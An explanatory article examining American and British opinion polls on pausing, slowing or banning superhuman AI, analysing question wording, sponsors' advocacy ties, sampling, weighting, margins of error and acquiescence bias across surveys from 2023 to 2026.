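# Opinion polls on whether superhuman AI should be built at all

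## What the polls ask and how they are taken

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have asked the public whether companies should develop AI more capable than humans, and whether governments should delay or forbid it. Several of the organisations that pay for these polls also campaign for limits on AI and present the results to lawmakers. Most of the polls report majorities for restraint, but they differ in what would be restrained and for how long, so the percentages mean little unless the reader knows the questions, the sponsors and the sampling methods.

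### Four questions

A headline about public opposition to AI can be based on any of four kinds of question. The mildest is whether AI is moving too fast. People who say yes are uneasy about the pace but are not necessarily endorsing a law. In March 2023, for instance, the consultancy Public First asked Americans whether to accelerate AI development, slow it or keep the same pace. A stronger question is whether to halt some kind of AI development temporarily, either for a set time or until a condition is met. A conditional ban is stronger still and would lift once a system passes a stated test, such as proof that it is safe and controllable. People who choose an unconditional ban, the strongest option, think nobody should ever build the technology.

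Levels of support differ between these questions, even among the same respondents. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of American polls that the research group updated until January 2024, includes a July 2023 survey in which 72% wanted slower AI development but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause.

The two kinds of ban are the easiest to confuse, because supporters of either oppose building superhuman AI today. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, respondents could say that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can control it. The firm counted both groups as "not bought in", although people who gave the second answer may very much want superhuman AI once it is safe.

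A label can also make an option sound stricter than it is. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) uses "an outright ban" for an option that would bar systems more powerful than today's only until research proves them safe. The ban would cover any such system, superhuman or not.

### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

Much of the polling followed two public statements, both organised by the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. The letter said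 that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Pollsters responded quickly, and AI Impacts lists a YouGov survey of more than 20,000 Americans, dated 3 April, that included a question about a six-month pause.

In October 2025 the institute released a much shorter statement with a different target. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's own announcement, which its website now dates March 2026). By the institute's count, about 32,000 people had signed the 2023 letter and more than 134,000 had signed the 2025 statement.

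Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, said in the same announcement that "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." His description is fair, since the prohibition can end, but the signatories did not say who would declare that a scientific consensus exists or how large a majority counts as buy-in. The buy-in condition also made polling part of the case for the prohibition. The institute published its own poll alongside the statement and cited it as proof that the public had not consented.

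### What counts as superhuman

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Bryson Gillette showed respondents a similar description, with examples such as designing better AI systems and outmanoeuvring human organisations. Its survey also had a lower category, expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that match human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish or drafting binding contracts. Respondents also read that several companies were working on such systems, and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks.

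Other pollsters have used the looser phrase "smarter-than-human AI", often without defining it or saying which tasks it refers to. In an August 2023 poll for the news site Axios that AI Impacts lists, 22% of Americans said that AI was already smarter than humans. If those respondents read the phrase literally, they would understand a ban on smarter-than-human AI to cover products already on sale.

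Campaigners do not share a definition either. Hardin describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", a weaker test than "virtually all". ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain and the United States, defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Respondents who picture AI more powerful than a nation have an extra reason to oppose it, whatever they think of intelligent software.

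### Who pays for the polls

Three of the sponsors have positions of their own. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It organised both statements and, in February 2026, announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It is also a donor to the publisher of Transformer, according to a disclosure in the outlet's news report on the 2025 statement and poll, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

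The AI Policy Institute describes itself as an independent research organisation, but AI Impacts labels it "a pro-caution advocacy organization". Its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying group, the AI Policy Network. In a funding appeal for 2026, the institute credited its polls with getting policymakers to take AI risk seriously, and pointed donors to a newspaper article in which a colleague called for guardrails on superintelligence. A set of mandatory safety standards comes out best in the institute's June 2026 report, ahead of a ban.

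ControlAI wants to prohibit building superhuman AI. It says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries, including Britain and the United States, and according to its *About Us* page it has drafted bills for those two countries. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that is free to lobby.

A sponsor with a cause can still run a sound poll, but it chooses the questions and the alternatives they offer, and it decides whether to publish the results. AI Impacts warns that two other groups on its list, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, may publish a survey or not depending on its results. Readers can check for loaded wording in the topline, the published document that gives each question's exact wording and overall percentages, but they have no way to check for polls that a sponsor did not publish.

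Many organisations poll on AI without campaigning on it, including news organisations such as Fox News and Reuters, universities such as Monmouth and Quinnipiac, the polling company Gallup, and the Pew Research Center, which states that it takes no policy positions. Their questions on the AI Impacts list are mostly about jobs, trust, regulation and worry, and few are about whether anyone should build superhuman AI. An early exception came in 2018, when the research centre GovAI asked Americans whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes its survey as, to the institute's knowledge, the first large one on attitudes to developing such systems, but GovAI's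 earlier question weakens that claim. A reader who excludes campaigners' polls will still find very little polling on a ban.

### How pollsters put the question

A forced-choice question asks respondents to pick between two or more stated positions, while an agree/disagree item asks whether they agree with a single statement. Agree/disagree items are prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and it is better practice to offer a choice between alternative statements. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute used forced choices for most policies and agree/disagree items for keeping AI under human control, so percentages from the two formats can't be ranked on a single scale.

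Polls about superhuman AI are also prone to collecting pseudo-opinions, which are answers that people with no prior view make up on the spot. Topline results don't distinguish these from settled convictions.

### How pollsters find respondents

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes how American pollsters usually recruit such samples for online panels. They draw home addresses at random from the Postal Service's near-complete list and write to the residents. People cannot sign themselves up, but some of those invited refuse, and nobody knows in advance who will, so even these panels do not fully meet the definition.

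Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up to take surveys, often for small rewards, after seeing an advertisement or visiting a rewards website. The AI Policy Institute found its 1,007 likely voters through Cint, a marketplace that supplies respondents from such panels. Bryson Gillette recruited by text message and from a panel. It writes that all respondents were "randomly selected", but its methodology statement names neither the panel nor the list of telephone numbers. Without those names, an outsider cannot tell how much of the sample was a probability sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, now expects its members to state this, in its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026).

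Pollsters then correct the sample by weighting. If graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of the population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 ÷ 50) and each non-graduate as 1.3 (65 ÷ 50), so that graduates make up 35% of the weighted sample. The AI Policy Institute weighted its respondents on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting cannot correct for a difference the pollster has not measured. If people who join survey panels are more at ease with computers than their neighbours of the same age, education and politics, the weighted sample will still contain too many people who are at ease with computers.

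### The margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people and a percentage near 50, where chance has the most room to act, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, and the 1.96 sets the width so that about 95 samples in 100 would fall within the margin. The formula gives ±2.2 percentage points for 2,000 interviews, the figure Bryson Gillette reports. It gives ±3.1 for 1,007 interviews, but the AI Policy Institute reports ±4.2 for its 1,007.

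Weighting probably explains the gap. When some respondents count for more than others, a few people can sway the result, so the poll is only as precise as a smaller simple random sample. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which the research organisation NORC defines as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin of error, so the institute's figure implies a design effect of (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 545 people.

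A common approximation gives a feel for that number: the design effect is roughly one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, when the average weight is 1. Weights of 0.7 and 1.3 in equal numbers produce a design effect of only 1.09. To reach 1.85 the weights need a standard deviation of about 0.92, so some of the institute's respondents must count several times as much as others. (It also marked down people who failed its attention checks, which would spread the weights further.)

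Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but its published margin of ±2.2 points doesn't account for the weighting. With the same design effect, the margin would be ±3.0 points, so the two surveys are closer in precision than they appear from their published margins. Margins are wider for subgroups. The smallest groups in the AI Policy Institute's report have roughly 200 people, which gives a margin of ±6.9 points by the simple formula and about ±9.4 with the design effect.

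This arithmetic assumes random selection, but members of an opt-in panel select themselves. In his slides for a May 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer reminded colleagues of AAPOR's warning that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading" (Langer 2026). The profession has not followed this warning very strictly. AAPOR (2016) lists the simple random sample formula among four common ways to estimate the precision of such samples, and the 2026 disclosure rules allow pollsters to report a figure if they explain the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions.

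The margin of error also doesn't account for a slanted question or an unrepresentative panel. In 2021 the Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to nearly 30,000 people across three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, then compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from official surveys and records. After identical weighting, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability-based panels by 2.6.

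Pew traced much of the opt-in error to bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested 11,114 opt-in respondents Pew Research Center had obtained through Cint's marketplace. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions. Screening with trap questions like the one about the space station cut that 7% to 1%, but Mercer warns that many ordinary attention checks miss most bogus respondents and wrongly flag honest ones. People who say yes to everything would inflate agreement both with a statement for banning superhuman AI and with one for racing ahead. Pew could measure its panels' errors by comparing answers with official records, but no such records exist for opinions about superhuman AI, so the equivalent error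 in these polls is unknown.

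## The six-month pause of 2023 in two sets of polls

Pollsters first asked Americans about the open letter calling for a pause less than two weeks after it was published. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed it by 29 March 2023, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. On 3 April YouGov (2023), a polling company with its own opt-in panel, asked 20,810 American adults about a pause, and 69% supported it. Support was about 60% when the company asked again a few days later, and 51% when the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own version of the poll on 14 April.

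### What respondents read

Respondents to the question of 3 April first read that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed an open letter. The signatories, they read, wanted researchers around the world to stop developing certain large AI systems for six months or longer, because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then asked whether respondents were for or against a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". A pause was strongly supported by 41% and somewhat supported by 28%, while 9% somewhat opposed it, 4% strongly opposed it and 18% were not sure.

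The introduction did not name any of the signatories or mention GPT-4, the request that governments step in if the laboratories refused, or any objections to a pause.

YouGov suspected that citing only the letter's supporters might have influenced the answers. From 7 to 11 April it polled 1,000 adult citizens, randomly giving each person one of three versions of the question. The plain version asked about a six-month pause without mentioning the letter. The original version repeated the wording of 3 April. The balanced version added a sentence that began "Critics said the letter overstated risks" and continued with the critics' warning that the letter endangered research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society".

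| Poll and version | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Uncommitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, original | 69 | 13 | 18 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, plain | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, original | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, balanced | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | 51 | 25 | 24 |

The uncommitted figures for 7–11 April are 100% minus support and opposition. For the plain version, AI Impacts lists 58% in support and 23% opposed, each one point higher than in the table, probably because of rounding. Other accounts of the April follow-up therefore give ranges of 58–61% in support and 19–23% opposed.

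YouGov's test was too small to support its conclusion that wording seemed to have little effect. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/333 + 0.25/333), or 7.6 percentage points, and weighting makes it wider. A counterargument could have lowered support for the pause by five points without the poll reliably detecting it.

Support under the original wording fell eight points in about a week, somewhat more than chance would usually produce, even with a group of only 333. The follow-up covered citizens rather than all adults, and it put the pause question after a series on possible causes of human extinction. If those questions had any effect, they probably made people more cautious, so they are a poor explanation for the fall. The first poll also came right after the letter's release, when the news was fresh. Since identical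 wording produced results eight points apart, a gap of similar size between two different polling organisations is weak evidence that wording made the difference.

### The replication of 14 April

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the Rethink Priorities poll, which the think tank funded with its own money. Elsey and Moss recruited respondents through Prolific, an online pool of people who take part in paid studies. The listing described the survey only as one about current attitudes, so people with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to choose it. Of 2,523 respondents, 2,444 completed the survey and passed two attention checks.

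The think tank used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate the views of American adults from these volunteers' answers. A statistical model first estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It then predicts the answers for every combination of those characteristics, such as older Republican women with degrees in Ohio, and averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of American adults who fit that combination. The 51% is therefore an estimate from a model. Elsey and Moss also tried conventional weighting that accounted for how often people used the internet, and the results hardly changed.

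They changed the question in three ways. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had written "more than 1,000". They included a short opposing view attributed to "other technology leaders", which gave both sides the same standing, whereas the balanced version had set unnamed critics against a thousand leaders. Finally, they offered a neutral answer as well as "don't know". The first two changes were meant to reduce demand effects, the pressure respondents feel to give the answer the question seems to favor.

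Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower support. Presenting the two sides as equals could well have mattered. Merely including a counterargument is a less likely explanation, since 60% supported a pause in the balanced version too. But no one randomly assigned respondents to the two organisations' wordings, so the effect of each change is unknown.

### How much the neutral option could explain

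Support in the replication was 7 to 10 points below 58–61%. Some of that gap could come from people who leaned towards a pause but chose a neutral answer when they had the option.

The balanced version is the closest match to the replication, which found support 9 points lower, opposition 5 points higher and the uncommitted share 4 points higher. A neutral option gives people a way to avoid taking sides, so it could have produced the extra 4 points of uncommitted answers, but it's hard to see how it would turn anyone into an opponent. If all 4 points came from supporters, the neutral option explains 4 points of the 9-point gap in support. If it drew from both sides in proportion to their size, support would have fallen from 60% to 57% (60 × 76/80), which explains 3 points. Comparisons with the plain and original versions, whose uncommitted shares were 3 and 4 points below the replication's,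 give similar results. The neutral option probably accounts for 2 to 4 points, or roughly a third to a half of the gap in support in each comparison.

This calculation uses net changes, so more people may have moved between answers than it shows. For example, 9% of the population might have chosen neutral on the longer scale but would have supported a pause on the four-point one, while some people who would have said "not sure" on the four-point scale opposed one on the longer scale. The totals would look the same, and the neutral option would explain the whole gap. Only a poll that randomly gave people one scale or the other could rule this out.

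A second pair of polls makes it less likely that a neutral option has such a large effect. In early June both organisations asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was slightly higher in the Rethink Priorities poll, which had a neutral option and estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, compared with 55% agreeing, 18% disagreeing and 27% not sure in YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), which had none.

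In both months the think tank also found more people on the "no" side, by 5 points in April and 8 in June. Part of the April gap may therefore reflect who answers surveys on Prolific rather than the question. The neutral share also varied with the wording. In June, 12% were neutral when Rethink Priorities asked whether they agreed with the statement, and 18% when it asked the same people whether they supported it.

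### Who wanted a pause

Women favoured a pause more than men did. Elsey and Moss estimated that opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women, although supporters outnumbered opponents in every group they examined. YouGov repeated the plain question in June with 2,000 citizens and found women in favour by 59% to 14% and men by 53% to 27%.

The evidence on party is less consistent. The April replication found no difference between parties in support for a pause, even though Democrats were more favourable than others to a federal agency regulating AI. Elsey and Moss suggest that respondents may have seen the pause as something the industry would impose on itself, without government. In the June poll, however, Republicans supported a pause by 63% to 18%, independents by 54% to 20% and Democrats by 53% to 24%. The ten-point difference in support between Republicans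 and Democrats is too large to be explained by sampling error in groups of roughly 520 and 700 people. It may have emerged after April, or the polls' different methods may have produced different results.

Differences by age and sex suggest that fear of superhuman AI does not fully explain support for a pause. In April, 60% of adults under 30 told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in June only 47% of the younger group supported a pause, compared with 61% of the older group. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but they were more likely to want a pause.

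Fear played some part in support for a pause. After allowing for demographic differences, Elsey and Moss found that support was higher among people who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. The differences between age groups and between men and women must have other causes, but neither organisation asked people for their reasons.

### Opinions on a new subject

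Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary. They wrote that the topic was "complicated and likely novel to most respondents" and that more work was needed to make sure such questions draw out real attitudes and not pseudo-opinions. They had begun a separate qualitative project to learn how people think about the questions.

They had good reason to be careful, because many respondents had probably never thought about a pause before a survey asked them about one. In a Pew Research Center (2023) survey of 11,201 adults, only 33% had heard or read a lot about AI by August, up from 26% the previous December. In June, 42% of the citizens in YouGov's sample said they never used AI tools. By the April replication's estimate, 72% of the population worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life.

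However, YouGov found that in all three April versions, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to favour a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. If support had come only from people who knew nothing about the technology, it should have been weaker among frequent users.

Results on the plain question were also steady, at 57% in April, 56% in June and 57% when YouGov asked again in August. This is weak evidence of settled views, because a new sample of people making up answers on the spot to the same wording may well produce the same percentages. It does show that support for a pause lasted beyond the first week of news about the letter.

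### From a pause to superhuman AI

In every version, including those with objections, many more Americans supported a temporary halt than opposed one. Few of them, therefore, thought that nobody should interrupt AI development, but this doesn't show whether they thought superhuman AI should exist.

The letter's threshold was GPT-4, which was far from superhuman. The YouGov polls didn't mention that threshold, so respondents could have taken "some kinds of AI development" to mean chatbots, image generators or driverless cars. A six-month pause is also a modest measure. Someone who hopes for superhuman AI could support it to give researchers time for safety work, while someone who wants an unconditional ban could oppose it as pointless. Support for a ban could therefore be higher or lower than the support these polls found for a pause.

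Elsey and Moss doubted that more extreme positions would have much mass appeal, because people expected substantial benefits from AI. In their survey, 48% thought it would do more good than harm, and 31% thought the reverse. Their guess was reasonable in May 2023, but they had not asked about a ban. Public First had asked about one in March, and AI Impacts records that 24% of its respondents thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) summarised the American polls as showing that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. However, a ban on all AI research would cover medical imaging and translation software, and people could easily reject that while wanting to forbid superhuman AI.

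The 2023 figures are also too dated to estimate opinion today. In April 2023, systems more powerful than GPT-4 were still a prospect, and respondents were reacting to a proposal about the next few months. Such systems have long since become ordinary products.

Both organisations asked whether AI would become smarter than people. In the 3 April poll, 57% thought this likely to happen eventually and 6% thought it already had, according to AI Impacts. In the replication, 67% thought it at least moderately likely. Most respondents apparently expected it to happen, but neither organisation asked whether anyone should prevent it.

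## Preventing smarter-than-human AI: two American surveys of 2023

Two organisations asked Americans about preventing smarter-than-human AI between May and September 2023, and each reported 63% in favour of prevention. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked voters whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group that studies how people regard animals and AI systems with apparent minds, asked adults whether they supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Because the two organisations asked about different measures and calculated their percentages from different totals, the matching figures are weaker confirmation than they appear.

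### AIPI's polls of voters

AIPI launched in August 2023 with the results of a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, conducted online from 18 to 21 July. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI wrote that the field had no organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues" and that it would fill the gap. Axios covered the poll on 9 August in *Exclusive poll* (2023), which included the fairly mild result that 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not.

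AIPI's headline was that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. AI Impacts, which quotes the answer options, lists different results for two versions of the question. When voters had read brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". In the other version, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI and 12% wanted to do both more quickly. A third account reports 72% for slower AI and 8% for faster AI on a short question, and 72% and 15% on a more detailed one. AIPI's announcement also contains an obvious slip, giving the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in the introduction and 86% in the list of findings. In every account, voters who wanted slower AI outnumbered those who wanted faster AI by roughly five to one or more, but the size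 of the smaller group is uncertain.

Support was lower for stronger measures. AI Impacts records that 62% agreed it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 26% disagreed. The legally enforced pause had 49% support and 25% opposition, and AIPI reported that Republicans favoured it by two to one. In the same July survey, a larger share, 65%, wanted developers to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 11% did not.

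The 63% came from AIPI's next survey, for which YouGov questioned 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September. The published margin of error was ±3.2 percentage points. The other 37% either rejected the aim of preventing superintelligence or were unsure. AIPI did not list the result in either of its September press releases. One of them, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, reports that 64% supported a government organisation to audit AI, 14% opposed it and 22% did neither. Since support was almost the same, a reasonable guess is that the 37% divided similarly on superintelligence.

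Opposition can look much larger when nobody is left undecided. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* includes a choice between erring on the side of caution, because AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and worrying that too much caution would deprive people of those benefits. Caution was chosen by 71% and the other option by 29%, with nobody undecided. By contrast, when asked whether anyone should be allowed to download powerful AI models, 47% were opposed, 23% were in favour and 30% took neither side.

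A regulatory goal is also vaguer than a ban. A voter who wants the government to prevent superintelligence may want a criminal law, or may think licences and audits would be enough. The goal also has no condition for lifting it, so people who would welcome superintelligence once it was safe had to decide for themselves whether to say yes.

### The AIMS supplement

The Sentience Institute has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021, mainly to track how Americans regard AI systems that might have feelings. In 2023 it added a one-time supplement on AI safety. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, report the answers of 1,099 American adults recruited from May to July through several commercial panels, including those of Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo. They matched the sample to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education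 and income. Weighting reduced the sample's precision only slightly because the sample was already close to the census figures. The design effect was 1.02 and the effective sample size was 1,082, which gives a margin of error of ±3.0 points by the simple formula.

The 63% agreed with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." The supplement did not define artificial general intelligence. The researchers deliberately left such terms undefined in their questions about timing because they wanted people's own understanding of them. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years and superintelligence in five, so some people who supported the ban may have been thinking of something only slightly better than current chatbots. The researchers did define sentience, as the capacity for positive and negative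 experiences such as happiness and suffering.

The table gives the share who agreed with each policy statement and the average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages come from a later analysis of the same survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

| Statement | Agree, of those with an opinion (%) | Average (1–7) |
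|---|---|---|
| Support public campaigns to slow AI | 71 | 4.88 |
| Support regulation that slows AI | 71 | 4.90 |
| Oppose regulation that slows AI | 37 | 3.40 |
| Support a ban on smarter-than-human AI | 63 | 4.66 |
| Support a global ban on data centres big enough to train it | 64 | 4.64 |
| Support a global ban on sentient AI | 69 | 4.82 |

Respondents were also willing to ban technologies that have little to do with superhuman AI. Of those with an opinion, 71% supported a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans" and 72% supported one on "robot-human hybrids". The ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular of the five, though by only a point. Given such similar levels of support, part of the support for that ban may come from a general dislike of strange-sounding technology.

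### People with no opinion

Respondents could decline to use the seven-point scale by choosing "no opinion". Pauketat and colleagues counted "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" as support, then divided by the number of people who had an opinion. People in the middle of the scale therefore stayed in the total and counted against the ban, while people with no opinion dropped out. If a share u of the sample had no opinion, then

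support among all adults = 63% × (1 − u)

This gives 57% if 10% had no opinion and 50% if 20% had none, so the 63% means a majority of all adults only if no more than about a fifth had no opinion. In YouGov's pause polls that April, about 20% were unsure. The AIMS share was probably lower, because undecided people could also choose the middle of the scale.

For the question on the pace of AI development, the researchers instead counted all respondents: 49% thought the pace too fast, 30% thought it fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were not sure. The 30% who thought the pace fine help to explain why AIPI's figure for slowing down was much higher, at 72%, since AI Impacts lists only slower and faster development among AIPI's answer options. When Public First offered keeping the same pace as an option in March, 39% chose it, 33% wanted to slow AI down and 11% wanted to speed it up.

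In the AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or 60% if those who were not sure are excluded. Both figures are below the 71% who wanted regulation to slow it down, so some respondents apparently supported slowing AI even though they did not think it was moving too fast.

### An estimate of acquiescence

The AIMS policy items were all agree/disagree statements, so respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown may have inflated every figure in the table. The two statements on regulation allow an estimate of this effect because they differ only in the words "support" and "oppose". Among people with an opinion, 71% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI and 37% agreed that they opposed it. The total is 108%, so at least about 8% must have agreed with both statements.

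The averages lead to a similar estimate. A consistent person's answers to the two statements add up to 8, such as a 6 for supporting regulation and a 2 for opposing it. The averages Bullock and colleagues report, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, which is 0.30 too high. Someone who chose "agree" (6) both times would have a total of 12, 4 too many, so 7.5% of respondents doing this would account for the excess (0.30 ÷ 4). If they chose "somewhat agree" (5) both times, it would take 15% (0.30 ÷ 2). Both are net figures, because people who disagreed with both statements would have lowered the total and offset some of the acquiescence.

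If 8% to 15% of respondents would also have agreed to a ban on smarter-than-human AI whatever the statement said, subtracting them from the 63% who agreed leaves 48% to 55% who agreed because of what it said. Excluding them from the total as well puts support among the remaining respondents at 56% to 60%. Acquiescence therefore made the majority look larger, but there would probably have been a majority without it.

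This may overstate the problem. Bullock and colleagues used separate statements instead of a single two-sided scale to capture "mixed preferences", and a person can sensibly want one kind of regulation and oppose another. Others may have misread the statement about opposing a slowdown. But acquiescence could be more common on the ban, where many people had less information on which to base an answer. The survey's attention check would not have caught people who agreed with everything, because respondents passed it by choosing "Agree".

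Other patterns in the data suggest that most people were responding to the content of the statements. Trust in AI and support for bans were negatively correlated, at −0.38. People who agreed with everything would have scored high on both, because trust was also measured with agree/disagree statements, such as "I trust robots". Education made no difference to support for bans, but it probably would have if acquiescence explained much of that support.

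The best predictor of support for bans was a belief that AI is dangerous. Bullock and colleagues averaged support for the three AI bans in the table into one score, and did the same for agreement with four statements about harm, including one that AI was likely to cause human extinction. After controlling for demographics and trust, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.59 standard deviations in support for bans. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated this figure, since agreeing with any of the seven meant taking the more cautious view. Only 48% of those with an opinion agreed that extinction was likely, so at least 15% or so supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI without holding that view.

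Demographic differences were small. Older people, women, conservatives and people with higher incomes were somewhat more in favour of bans. Political views made no difference to support for slowing AI down. People who saw or used AI more often were less keen to slow it down, but no less keen on bans.

### The ban on sentient AI in later waves

The question about banning smarter-than-human AI was part of the one-time supplement, but the main AIMS survey has repeatedly included one about banning sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support among people with an opinion was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. It reached 66% in November and December 2024. The institute ran another wave and a new supplement in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results for bans from either.

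Support therefore rose by eight points in three years, but the 2023 figures are a reason to treat this rise with caution. Support for the ban on sentient AI was 62% in the main survey and 69% in the supplement. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each had about 1,100 respondents and the margin of error on the difference is a little over four points. The samples came from the same panels, but the surrounding questions were different. The main survey was about the moral treatment of sentient AI, while the supplement was about risk and safety. Questions about danger may have made people more willing to ban sentient AI, and could have done the same for smarter-than-human AI.

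The choice of panel also affected the results. In 2024 the researchers gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 people on Prolific and 1,099 from their usual panels. Even after weighting, 57% of the Prolific sample supported banning sentient AI, compared with 66% of the usual sample. Prolific users had more experience of AI: 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. Yet on an index of caution about sentient AI, differences in demographics and experience accounted for less than a tenth of the gap. The difference between the panels makes it more likely that the use of Prolific partly explains the low support for a pause in the Rethink Priorities replication of April 2023.

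Support for a similar ban was much weaker in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked members of the American public to rate policies on a scale centred on zero, with negative numbers for disagreement. The average for a government ban on AI with subjective experience was −0.13, close to neutral, while the average for regulating such AI now was 0.81. Respondents did not seem to be agreeing with everything, since the average was −0.35 for developers trying to build such systems and 0.37 for developers trying to avoid building them. The sample, the scale and the name for the technology all differ from those of AIMS, so the contrast cannot be attributed to any one of them. It does show that the 69% support for banning sentient AI depends partly on how the survey was done, and the 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI may be just as sensitive to the way researchers ask.

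### Comparing the two results

The two results match only because AIPI included undecided voters in its percentages and the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey excluded people with no opinion. As a share of everyone questioned, the AIPI figure is 63%, while the AIMS figure is between 50% and 57% if 10% to 20% had no opinion. Excluding undecided voters would raise the AIPI figure to about 80%, assuming that 14% of voters were opposed (63 ÷ 77), compared with 63% in AIMS. Even with identical questions, an exact match would have been partly luck, because the margin of error on the difference between two samples of this size is more than four points.

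The wording of the questions explains AIPI's higher figure on a common basis better than differences between the panels do. Preventing superintelligence is an aim that people can support without endorsing any particular law, whereas the AIMS statement was about a ban. The word "superintelligence" may also sound more alarming than "artificial general intelligence", even with "smarter than humans" attached. AIMS respondents were probably no more reluctant than YouGov's to restrict AI in general. The AIMS supplement repeated YouGov's original question about a six-month pause word for word and counted everyone. It found 69% support, the same as YouGov on 3 April and eight points more than YouGov a week later. AIPI surveyed voters, while the Sentience Institute surveyed all adults, which could also account for some of the gap.

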